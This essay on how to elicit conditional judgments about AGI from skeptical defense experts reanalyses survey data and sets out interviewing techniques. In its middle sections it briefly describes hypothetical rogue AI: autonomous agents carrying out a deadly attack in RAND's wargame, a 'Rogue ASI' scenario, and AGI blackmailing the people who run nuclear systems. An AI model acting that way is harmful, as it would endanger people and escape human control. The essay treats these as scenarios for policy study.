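The twenty people who answered "never" were rejecting the step to superintelligence, which doesn't tell us whether they also doubted AGI. One of the main results seems to exclude them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81 percent expect superintelligence within ten years of AGI. But twenty people are 18 percent of 111, so if everyone answered, at most 82 percent could have given a date. The 81 percent is therefore probably a share of those who gave a date, and it would be about 66 percent with the twenty included. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no matching count of people who said that AGI would never arrive.

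A skeptic could also leave the AGI question blank. The date questions were optional, and IST calculated each percentage from valid answers only, so the 80 percent figure excludes anyone who skipped the question.

The 17 people with inconsistent percentiles gave their dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date that came before their 50 percent date. IST kept their best guesses and discarded their other dates. Two other people gave all three dates exactly backward, and IST reordered them. Most of these errors probably come from unfamiliarity with percentiles, but the format is also awkward for skeptics. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance that AGI never arrives has no 90 percent date to give, because their probability that it will have arrived by any given date never rises above 70 percent.

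IST also combined everyone's dates into a single curve by fitting a bell curve with unequal sides to each person's three dates and drawing random years from those curves. These curves assign no probability to AGI never arriving. For someone who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050, the fitted curve gives a chance above 99 percent that AGI arrives by 2070. But that person may think most of the 10 percent left after 2050 is the chance that AGI never arrives.

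When asked how AI will reshape conflict, 32 percent of respondents were unsure, which was the most common answer. Another 23 percent expected new great-power conflict, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. Counting the unsure respondents as rejecting a premise about AGI would be a mistake, because the question as published doesn't contain one.

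The published findings on warfare all refer to "AI" without giving a capability level or a date. For example, 62 percent of respondents put AI that speeds up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow among their top three military risks, and 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. One respondent may have pictured the software in use in May 2026 and another AGI in 2035. On escalation, 12 percent chose "other", and most of them in effect asked for a more specific premise, explaining that the answer would depend on things like how countries use AI and which country is ahead.

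IST was more specific in other questions, which asked about integrating "current and near-term AI" into nuclear command and control and about improvements in cyber defense over the next five years. The report doesn't include the questionnaire, so the warfare questions may have contained details that don't appear in the findings. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that every finding rests on the assumption that AI "has the potential to be extraordinarily powerful". Nothing in the published material shows that IST told respondents to assume this.

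The 54 percent is therefore not a conditional judgment about AGI, and the published tables aren't enough to derive one. The same respondents also estimated when AGI would arrive, and the Institute for Security and Technology has invited other researchers to collaborate on further analysis of the data. Collaborators could check whether respondents who gave late dates were more likely to choose "unsure" or "no significant change". If they were, doubts about AGI may have affected the answers about war.

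### Do defense experts think AGI is unlikely?

Most of the people who gave IST a date for AGI don't reject the premise. Eighty percent of them gave a best guess of 2035 or earlier, which means they think AGI is at least as likely as not by then. Blank answers probably don't change this. At least 42 of the 111 respondents would have had to skip the question for that group to fall short of a majority of all 111.

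A bigger problem is that 239 of the 350 people invited didn't complete the survey. Even if all 111 respondents gave a date, only about 89 of them expected AGI by 2035. For a majority of the 350 to hold that view, another 87 people, or 36 percent of those who didn't complete the survey, would have to share it. That seems quite possible, but there are reasons to think they were more skeptical than the respondents.

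Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also publicly announced the project six months before the survey opened. The announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), lists AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic loss of control among the subjects. It names the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on steering powerful technologies away from harm, as the project's partner and supporter. Officers who think AGI is a marketing term had little reason to spend 40 minutes on the survey.

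The sample also isn't mainly military planners. Fifty-five percent of respondents listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while 35 percent listed defense, command and control, and weapons. Some listed more than one area. IST hasn't published separate AGI dates for the defense group. Timing may also have affected the answers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened right after the news of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability.

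*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check from a survey on broader subjects. The Atlantic Council surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Most of the published questions were about topics such as Taiwan, NATO and nuclear weapons, so respondents are less likely to have taken part because of an interest in AI. The survey defined AGI as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", and 58 percent of respondents expected it by 2036.

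The two surveys suggest that a large minority of security experts, perhaps between a fifth and two fifths, are skeptical of AGI, but neither supports the belief that the group as a whole thinks it unlikely. The skeptical share could be higher among serving officers and planners. Better evidence may be slow to come, since Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, as saying that her organization had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

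### Why respondents refuse, and the replies

In optional comments on the IST survey, a "vocal minority" rejected AGI and superintelligence as a frame for thinking about policy (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Finding 17). A person can expect AGI in 2032 and still dislike questions about it. The report doesn't give the size of this minority or the dates its members gave for AGI.

Some respondents object that the concept of AGI is too vague. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Some AI researchers have a similar complaint. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that intelligence and generality, the two ideas that make up AGI, are contested, and that the field should pursue several specific goals instead. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Dispatch article that CNAS also posted, accepts that nobody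 knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argues that policymakers must still consider the risks and take precautions before it is too late.

That reply may be right about policy, but it doesn't justify a vague survey question. IST's definition allows for different levels of autonomy, so it covers both a system that only answers questions and one that could run a cyber campaign for months by itself. A planner could reasonably expect these systems to have very different military effects and decline to give a single number. This is a good reason to ask for a clearer premise, but not to refuse every premise about very capable AI, because a researcher can describe what a system does without using the word AGI.

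Other respondents distrust the companies that define AGI. One IST respondent wrote that companies "have an incentive to define AGI in a specific way", and there was also a complaint that companies will keep manipulating the definition to attract investment. Many respondents also worried that the government lacks the expertise to check what companies tell it. These are good reasons to doubt a company that announces AGI, but they matter much less when respondents only have to suppose that AGI exists, because the supposition doesn't rely on anyone's announcement. They would matter if the survey borrowed a company's definition. A company that wanted to claim AGI early might choose an undemanding definition, and a low estimate of the military effects would then be correct.

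One respondent raised a different objection, that the national security community can improve its capabilities whatever anyone thinks about the likelihood of AGI or superintelligence. This is true for many decisions. Respondents said AI-literate staff, data systems that work together and faster procurement were key to the military's use of AI, and all of these would help whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. But a government deciding whether to race China to AGI, or how much to spend on hiding its submarines from much better sensors, needs an estimate of what AGI would do.

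Anyone who objects that policy can ignore AGI is also making a conditional judgment, that the best policy is about the same with AGI as without it. A researcher can test this by asking about particular decisions, such as "If you learned that AGI would exist by 2035, would you still order the same submarines?" An expert who wouldn't change anything on a long list either expects AGI to make little military difference or thinks that nothing the government does now would help. The researcher can ask which, and the answer will be the conditional judgment that the expert had declined to give.

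Some experts have technical doubts. In a comment on the Atlantic Council survey, published by Aylward and colleagues, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's technology programs, says it isn't clear that more data and computing power will lead to "true artificial thinking". This doubt could justify a low probability of AGI by 2035, and a survey should record it as part of the respondent's timeline belief. Respondents who share the doubt can still estimate what would happen if it turned out to be wrong.

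### Premises that threaten a theory

Respondents may have reasons for rejecting a premise beyond the ones they give. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about ways history could have gone differently. A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons prevent major wars between the countries that have them. Experts who were strongly committed to such a rule and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject "close-call" counterfactuals, which imply that an event the expert has already explained could easily have turned out very differently. For example, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis has a reason to dislike the idea that one nervous submarine captain could have started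 a war.

AGI may threaten theories in the same way. Suppose a scholar has argued for thirty years that armed forces take decades to absorb a new technology. When asked a question in which AGI leads to a decisive advantage within five years, the scholar may find it more comfortable to attack the idea of AGI than to work out whether the theory would still hold.

This is an extrapolation, because Tetlock and Lebow's close-call counterfactuals concerned past events, while AGI is a hypothetical future one. A theory can also legitimately lower a conditional judgment. James Fearon, for example, takes the premise as given and argues that because of deterrence, a state with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. An interviewer can usually tell the difference by asking whether the expert doubts that AGI will arrive or that it would lead to a decisive advantage.

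Tetlock and Lebow's experiments had more encouraging results. Many experts surprised themselves when the researchers prompted them to imagine the consequences of what-if scenarios. But the more effort experts put into imagining these scenarios, the greater the risk that they assigned too much probability to too many of them. A researcher who presses a reluctant planner to imagine AGI in great detail might therefore replace an answer that is too low with one that is too high.

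If Tetlock and Lebow's result carries over to AGI, respondents who reject the premise will tend to hold the firmest theories about military power. Their conditional judgments would probably have differed from other respondents', so losing or distorting their answers will bias the group's average.

### What rejection does to an average

Suppose a researcher asks 100 defense experts for P(M | A), the probability of a decisive advantage given AGI. Sixty of them would answer 50 percent. The other 40 doubt that AGI will arrive, and they would answer 10 percent if they reasoned from the premise. If everyone does so, the mean is:

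(60 × 50 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 34 percent

Now suppose half of the skeptics skip the question:

(60 × 50 + 20 × 10) / 80 = 40 percent

Suppose instead that everyone answers, but half of the skeptics silently discount their 10 percent to 1 percent:

(60 × 50 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 32.2 percent

Skipping raises the mean by 6 points, and discounting lowers it by 1.8. If a survey of AI researchers gave a mean of 40 percent, skipping would make the two groups appear to agree exactly, although the real gap is 6 points.

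These errors can also cancel. If 6 skeptics skip the question and 16 discount their answers, the mean is (60 × 50 + 18 × 10 + 16 × 1) / 94, which is again 34 percent. The average is correct even though more than half of the skeptics rejected the premise, so a plausible mean is not evidence that respondents accepted it.

This example assumes that people who doubt AGI will arrive also expect less from it, which may not be true. The retired admiral in the first section thought AGI unlikely but was almost sure that it would produce a decisive advantage if it arrived. The next table keeps the 60 experts who answer 50 percent and changes what the 40 skeptics would say if they reasoned from the premise. As before, discounting means that half of the skeptics give a tenth of their real answer.

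| Skeptics' real answer | True mean | Half of skeptics skip | Half of skeptics discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 34% | 40% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% | 49.8% |

Skipping moves the mean toward the views of the people who still answer, so it can raise the mean, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Discounting always lowers the mean, and lowers it most when the skeptics' real answers are high. In the bottom row, the mean drops by more than 16 points. The skeptics there believe AGI would transform war, but their recorded answers make the group look less worried about AGI than it is.

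How researchers handle "unsure" answers matters for the same reason. Excluding them has the same effect on the mean as if those respondents had skipped the question. If researchers instead count "unsure" as 50 percent, and half of the skeptics in the original example choose it, the mean rises to 42 percent, which is further from the truth than the mean without those answers.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem. With 60 experts at 50 percent and 40 skeptics at 10 percent, the median is 50 percent whether the skeptics answer, skip the question or discount their answers, so it doesn't show how they responded. The median can also change sharply when a few skeptics skip. If 55 skeptics would answer 10 percent and 45 other experts would answer 50 percent, the median is 10 percent when everyone answers. If 20 of the skeptics skip the question, 35 remain and the median rises to 50 percent.

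The IST survey provides a real example of a headline result with many missing answers, though on a different question. It asked respondents how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and how much risk society should accept in return for leadership in AI. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology said that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 of the 111 respondents had given a concrete answer to both questions, and 34 of those 56 (61 percent) made up the majority. If the other 55 had all put the risk below their limit, the share would have been 31 percent. If they had all put it at or above their limit, the share would have been 80 percent.

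## Ways to get a doubting expert to reason within a premise

Researchers can often get conditional judgments from skeptics without changing their minds about AGI. Intelligence analysts and game designers have developed several techniques for this, though most of the evidence about them comes from other topics.

### Assuming the event and explaining how it happened

*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for US intelligence analysts, describes a technique called "What If?" analysis and recommends it for challenging a firm belief that something won't happen. The analyst assumes that an unlikely event has happened and explains how it came about. To do this, the analyst chooses a trigger, works backward from the event to say what must have happened at each stage, and lists signs that would have shown it was coming.

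An interviewer might tell a planner, "It is January 2036, and AGI has existed for several months. How did it come about?" Suppose the planner believes that AI will always handle messy information badly, such as conflicting reports from a battlefield. The planner could answer that a new training method fixed this weakness, then work out who found it, what it cost and how long rivals took to copy it. The planner no longer has to defend the doubt, because it is now part of the story.

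The interviewer also learns which route to AGI the planner has in mind, which can make a large difference to a skeptic's conditional judgment.

"What If?" analysis only explains how AGI arrived. To get a conditional judgment, the interviewer still has to ask what AGI would do to military power. A determined skeptic can also take part in the exercise but still reject the premise by choosing an absurd trigger, such as a gift from aliens. If the skeptic really can't think of another route, any answer about military effects will depend on the aliens, and the interviewer should probably suggest a more ordinary route.

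Psychologists call a similar technique prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that a future event has already occurred and then explain why it happened. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested it in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave longer explanations, with more specific actions and events, when the experimenters presented the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference when the outcome was equally certain. An interviewer should therefore say "AGI exists" rather than "AGI may exist", but doesn't need an elaborate story about looking back from 2050.

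The experiments in this study measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. Many people cite the study as showing more than this. For example, the psychologist Gary Klein wrote in a 2007 article on planning that prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The experiments also didn't test people who objected to the event, so they are only indirect evidence that the technique reduces rejection.

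### The "Day After" method

RAND's "Day After" exercises give skeptics a specific task. In *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996), Roger Molander, Andrew Riddile and Peter Wilson describe an early version, set in 2000, about cyberattacks during a Persian Gulf crisis. Participants advised on the crisis as it developed, then on its aftermath, and finally returned to the present to discuss how the government should prepare. The last step gives skeptics a reason to cooperate, because someone who thinks an attack is unlikely can still say what preparation would have helped.

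RAND adapted the method to AGI in 2025. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, each a two-hour session that required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on national security. They represented the interests of their assigned office but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it. In this role, a retired general who doubts the scenario can recommend isolating data centers without personally endorsing anything.

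The organizers set the exercise 12 to 18 months in the future and told participants to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise changed little. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants received confirmation that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

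The first turn deliberately left open who was behind the attack, and participants in all four runs argued about it. After the second turn, they discussed what the agents wanted and how to communicate with them. RAND's analysts list seven key issues from the discussions, and none of them is whether such agents could exist.

The players in Two Moonshots, the exercise about a Chinese AGI program that Predd and colleagues describe, did question the premise, perhaps because the news came from a company that wanted government support. In Robot Insurgency, the organizers confirmed the facts themselves. The scenarios differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a researcher who wants conditional judgments should probably have the facilitator state that AGI exists.

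It is also unclear how many skeptics took part in Robot Insurgency. The organizers looked for officials whose work involved AI policy or might be affected by AGI, along with others who had shown an interest in AI. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations. The notetakers focused on key issues, missing capabilities and plans the government would need, so they may not have recorded a passing remark that the scenario was silly. A skeptic in a group can also go along with the discussion without reasoning from the premise. Someone who can imagine AGI arriving in 2045 may find it much harder to imagine it arriving next year.

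### Several premises side by side

Some skeptics feel that answering a question about one future amounts to endorsing it. Asking about several futures that can't all come true reduces this problem. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing five scenarios for 2030. In these scenarios, ASI means AI that far exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive work.

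| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls the most advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Many companies in many countries |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI | Many companies and states |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more companies or states |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or state |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody |

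Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside which future is most likely and consider each one with the question "What if they occurred?" They also give skeptics a reason to do so, arguing that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years, the consequences would be so large that governments would be irresponsible not to prepare. An official who gives AGI a 5 percent chance can accept this argument without changing that estimate, but it is less likely to persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand.

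Telling participants that the organizers also doubted some of the scenarios could help, since it shows that someone can take a scenario seriously for an hour without endorsing it. The organizers call the assumption behind AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and consider human control of ASI highly unlikely, but they included both because the consequences seemed worth exploring.

The published notes suggest that participants reasoned within the premises. In the discussion of an ASI under US control, some thought it might solve all of the world's problems. Others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, which ASI wouldn't necessarily supply, and some pointed out that supply chains and energy would limit it. Conditional questions are meant to bring out such disagreements about what ASI would do. Participants discussing AI Stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would transform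 national security anyway. A survey that covers only a world with AGI would miss this.

One participant said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This is only one comment, but it fits the idea that intelligence officials are used to reasoning about events they don't expect.

The organizers favored extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They also left out a world with AGI but no ASI, because they expect AGI to lead to ASI almost immediately. A defense expert who can accept AGI but not a sudden jump to ASI therefore has no scenario to work with. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report no probabilities from participants, so readers can't tell whether skeptical participants answered differently from the rest.

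A researcher can also lay out competing views of AI as a technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 people and describes three:

- In the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and its limits will persist. People who hold it compare AI to cryptocurrencies and to earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment.
- In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but changes institutions over decades, as steam and electricity did.
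- In the "autonomous power" view, AI may come to act for itself and could exceed human abilities within years. Comparisons here are with biological evolution or pandemics.

An interviewer could ask a planner which view is closest to their own, then ask what would happen to the military balance under each. A planner who chooses "mirage" has put their doubt on record and may then find it easier to answer for "autonomous power". The Federation of American Scientists also suggests questions for exposing the assumptions behind policy proposals, including what evidence would support or challenge them and whether it would arrive in time to act on. Such questions also work on skeptics, who would find it hard to flatly refuse one like "What would you have to see by 2030 to take AGI seriously?"

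This approach works only if the researcher treats the skeptic's view as seriously as the others. The Federation of American Scientists largely sets aside the mirage view after the first chapter of its report, because the report's questions about global risk are easier to see under the other two views. That is reasonable for a report on global risk, but an interviewer who did the same would give skeptics good reason to think nobody wanted their opinion.

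### Letting the expert write the argument

A skeptic writing a commissioned paper can state a doubt once and then move on. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each contributor could define AGI for themselves, so one who disliked the usual definitions could replace them instead of refusing the task.

James Fearon's paper in the collection covers AI from current systems to superintelligence, and he says his arguments don't depend much on when the more advanced kinds arrive. He objects to premises without limits, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if AGI could take over a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it, Fearon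 isn't sure what anyone could do. If AGI could build a perfect missile defense, the rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the country, unless AGI could also detect all the smuggling, and so on.

Fearon's solution is to ask what even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't break the laws of physics, for example, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by flipping a coin in private. An interviewer could put the same question to a skeptic who complains that AGI means magic.

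Weisiger's essay for Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), shows especially clearly how a defense scholar can assume AGI for the sake of argument and still doubt that the first country to get it would gain a decisive advantage. Weisiger, a political scientist, says he isn't equipped to judge how likely AGI is in the near future and will discuss only its effects. He then considers two possible advantages, better decisions and faster ones.

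Enemies avoid being predictable, which limits how much better decisions can help. If a defender mixes its strategies, even a perfect intelligence will lose a significant share of the time. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on the French and British misjudging where the main attack would come. If they had moved forces toward the Ardennes sooner, they could have cut off the German army. AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

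Speed could matter more, for instance if AGI directed swarms of drones faster than people can react. But the war in Ukraine shows that each innovation prompts countermeasures, from jamming to simple nets. Both sides would also destroy each other's equipment quickly, so how fast factories could replace it would limit what AGI could achieve. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a rival's most important interests. Even a decisive military victory might not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

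In these arguments, Weisiger gives reasons for a low P(M | A) without making any claim about P(A). He expects AGI to bring real military benefits, but he thinks much of the gain from speed would come before AGI and the advantage of reaching AGI first would be fairly small.

One of Weisiger's arguments comes close to redefining the premise. He extrapolates from current AI's basic reasoning failures to suggest that a military AGI would have blind spots that enemies could exploit. It might, but a system at human level across most cognitive work would presumably have fewer of them than the AI available when he wrote. He also argues that AGI cyberattacks would have no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks, but Fearon can't rule out that AGI would manipulate the people on the other side. Weisiger made these arguments in an essay, so readers can't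 ask him about either point, as an interviewer could have.

Commissioned papers also attract people willing to write about AGI, since an officer who thinks the subject is a waste of time will probably turn down the commission. An author who accepts may never state a probability.

### Recording the doubt first

The simplest technique is to ask for the expert's probability of AGI, and their objections, before asking them to suppose anything. A planner who has said "5 percent, because the companies exaggerate" can answer the conditional question with 60 percent without appearing to believe the companies. The interviewer can promise that anyone who publishes the 60 percent will publish the 5 percent next to it. The technique should help most with silent discounting. It won't do much for experts who object that AGI is too vague, since they need a clearer premise.

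This technique could backfire, and the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A planner who has just said 5 percent may give another low number to sound consistent. One who has spent ten minutes explaining why AGI is impossible may then be less willing to imagine it. The interviewer should keep this part short and say plainly that the next question is a different one.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

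All of these techniques ask people to treat AGI as real for a while, and doing so can change what they believe. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but there was no such effect on predictions of the team's record.

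Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. A vivid briefing might therefore raise a planner's estimate even if nobody asks the planner to explain how AGI came about.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they look for supporting evidence, interpret evidence in its favor, and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true makes them more confident in it. A conditional question about AGI is such a task, so no wording will completely avoid this effect.

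These studies don't show how large the effect would be for experts who have held a view of AGI for years. But it could easily matter. Suppose a planner gives P(A) = 0.05, P(M | A) = 0.6 and P(M | not A) = 0.05. After an afternoon in an AGI exercise, the planner's P(A) rises to 0.15 and the other answers stay the same:

Before: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.03 + 0.0475 = 0.0775

After: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.09 + 0.0425 = 0.1325

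The planner's overall forecast of a decisive advantage rose from about 8 percent to 13 percent only because the researcher asked about P(A) after the exercise. Researchers should therefore ask for P(A) before they describe any scenario, which in a workshop means before the briefing or the background paper. Waiting a few days after the exercise to ask may not remove the effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite an experiment in which people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later.

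Asking for P(A) again at the end is still useful. If a planner's estimate rises from 5 to 15 percent, the planner may have learned something, or imagining AGI may have made it seem more likely. The researcher can ask which new fact or argument changed the planner's mind. If the planner can't name one, the rise probably came from imagining AGI during the exercise.

Planners should also estimate the probability that AGI will arrive before they explain their objections. By Koehler's reasoning, explaining why AGI won't arrive should make them more confident that it won't.

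Imagining can also distort the conditional judgment. If an interviewer asks, "AGI has given China a decisive advantage. How did it happen?", the planner has to treat both the premise and the outcome as true, which could raise the planner's estimate of P(M | A). It is safer to use "What If?" analysis only for the arrival of AGI and leave the outcome open.

If the interviewer does want the planner to think through an outcome, Hirt and Markman's experiments suggest asking for two. In three experiments, participants explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event before judging how likely they were. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because people went on to consider other possibilities. The benefit depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed. The interviewer should therefore ask the planner to describe one way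 AGI could lead to a decisive advantage and one believable way it could fail to. A less plausible alternative, such as every country voluntarily giving up AGI, probably wouldn't help much.

### A sample script

This script for one interview question combines most of the techniques. The interviewer reads out the words in quotation marks.

1. "How likely is it that AI at or above human level across most cognitive work will exist by the end of 2035? Any number from 0 to 100 percent is fine." Write down the answer before going on.
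2. "What are your main reasons for that number?" Allow two minutes. "I'll keep your number and reasons with everything else you tell me. The next questions are about something different."
3. "Here are two worlds, both in January 2036. In the first, AI has improved but still falls short of people in much cognitive work. In the second, AI at or above human level across most cognitive work exists. Take that as a fact, not as a company's claim. You don't have to think either world is likely."
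4. "Start with the second world. How might that AI have come about?" If the expert can't think of a way, offer one and note that you did.
5. Read out the definition of a decisive military advantage. "Still in the second world, describe one way a great power could gain such an advantage by the end of 2040, and one believable way that none of them would."
6. "In that world, how likely is it that one of them gains it by then?"
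7. "Did you lower that number because you doubt the second world will happen? If so, what would it be without that doubt?" Record both numbers.
8. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the first world.
9. "Has your answer to the very first question changed? If so, what changed it?" Keep the original answer as the expert's P(A), and record the new one separately.

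## What a premise about AGI must specify

An expert who accepts the premise that AGI exists still has to decide what that world is like. An expert who pictures one American company with a two-year lead is answering a different question from one who pictures similar systems in a dozen countries. The wording of the premise determines how many of these details respondents have to fill in themselves.

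### Four kinds of premise

In the premise, a researcher can name AGI, describe what an AI system can do, give a system's result on a test, or state a change that matters to armed forces without mentioning a system.

| Kind of premise | Example | Gain in clarity | Loss in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | "AGI exists." | Little, since respondents supply their own definitions | None |
| Described capability | "AI can do nearly all expert work that doesn't require a body." | Respondents picture similar systems | Ignores powerful AI that doesn't fit the description |
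| Test result | "AI can solve this hacking task." | Anyone can check whether it has come true | Covers one skill under test conditions |
| Military quantity | "From 2030, undersea sensing improves ten times as fast." | Defense experts can reason from it without knowing about AI | Covers one possible effect of AGI |

The label "AGI" works badly as a premise because people disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. The forum post *Four Phases of AGI* lists some typical remarks, including that AGI arrives "−1 years from now" and that it will be "millions of times smarter than us". Someone who thinks AGI arrived last year will probably base their answer on what armed forces have done with AI so far.

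CNAS starts from a label with a short definition, "human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks", and then adds who has the system. Its report on the United States and China goes through four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other doesn't.
4. Both states have AGI.

A questionnaire could use each phase as a separate premise. The premise "AGI exists" covers both a world where one state has it and a world where both do, although a decisive advantage seems much more likely when only one does. It also leaves out the period when one state is about to succeed, which may be when the other has most reason to attack. CNAS's stipulation that AGI is imminent or already exists is too broad for a single probability because it covers worlds with and without AGI. CNAS also notes that the phases might blur together if AGI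 emerges gradually or nobody can observe it. A respondent told that China has AGI might then not know whether to assume that the US government has noticed.

Describing a capability can lead people who expect very different futures to agree. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together people who wrote a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world and two writers who expect gradual change, as with electricity. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, only faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. One side agreed even though it doesn't expect this to happen anytime soon.

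Part of this agreement came from the definition, though. A system that adapts as well as the best humans will necessarily be good at moving to new tasks. A military premise can go wrong in the same way. If it defines AGI as a system that beats the best officers at every part of fighting a war, respondents have little left to judge. The two sides still disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Those who expect gradual change think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, so they might find it hard to imagine an AGI that no army or business has ever used.

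### Premises based on test results

A test result is easier to verify. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to assume that a particular task was the hardest one a language model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with the model's help. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. The researchers also told the experts that a group without a language model would succeed 25 percent of the time.

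Seven experts, split into two groups, wrote down an estimate for each task, discussed it within their group and then revised it. For the easiest task, all seven final estimates were between 25.5 and 30 percent. For a task that had taken humans about four hours, the three final estimates in one group were 55, 60 and 60 percent, while both estimates in the other group were 33 percent.

Everyone had read the same description of the task, but the groups drew different conclusions about what else the model could do. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such a hard puzzle would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. Some experts also differed in whether they assumed the model could solve the task once or consistently. The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who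 had misread the question. With so few people, the exact numbers don't mean much, but the disagreement shows that a precise premise can still leave respondents to make the most important inference themselves.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a related study, found a slightly different pattern, in which harder test tasks increased the spread of experts' estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers, but not for probabilities. One expert gave the same answers however hard the task was. A test result gives little information about how many people would use a capability, or how often. But as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the total damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how often they succeed, and the harm from each success. Similarly, a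 high score would not indicate how many copies of the system each side could run in a war.

Test-based premises can also come true sooner than respondents expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

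An expert who learned this could raise their overall forecast to 1.5 percent, or decide that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought. Some later evidence supports the second response. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks in mid-2025. Among those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the language-model group to succeed.

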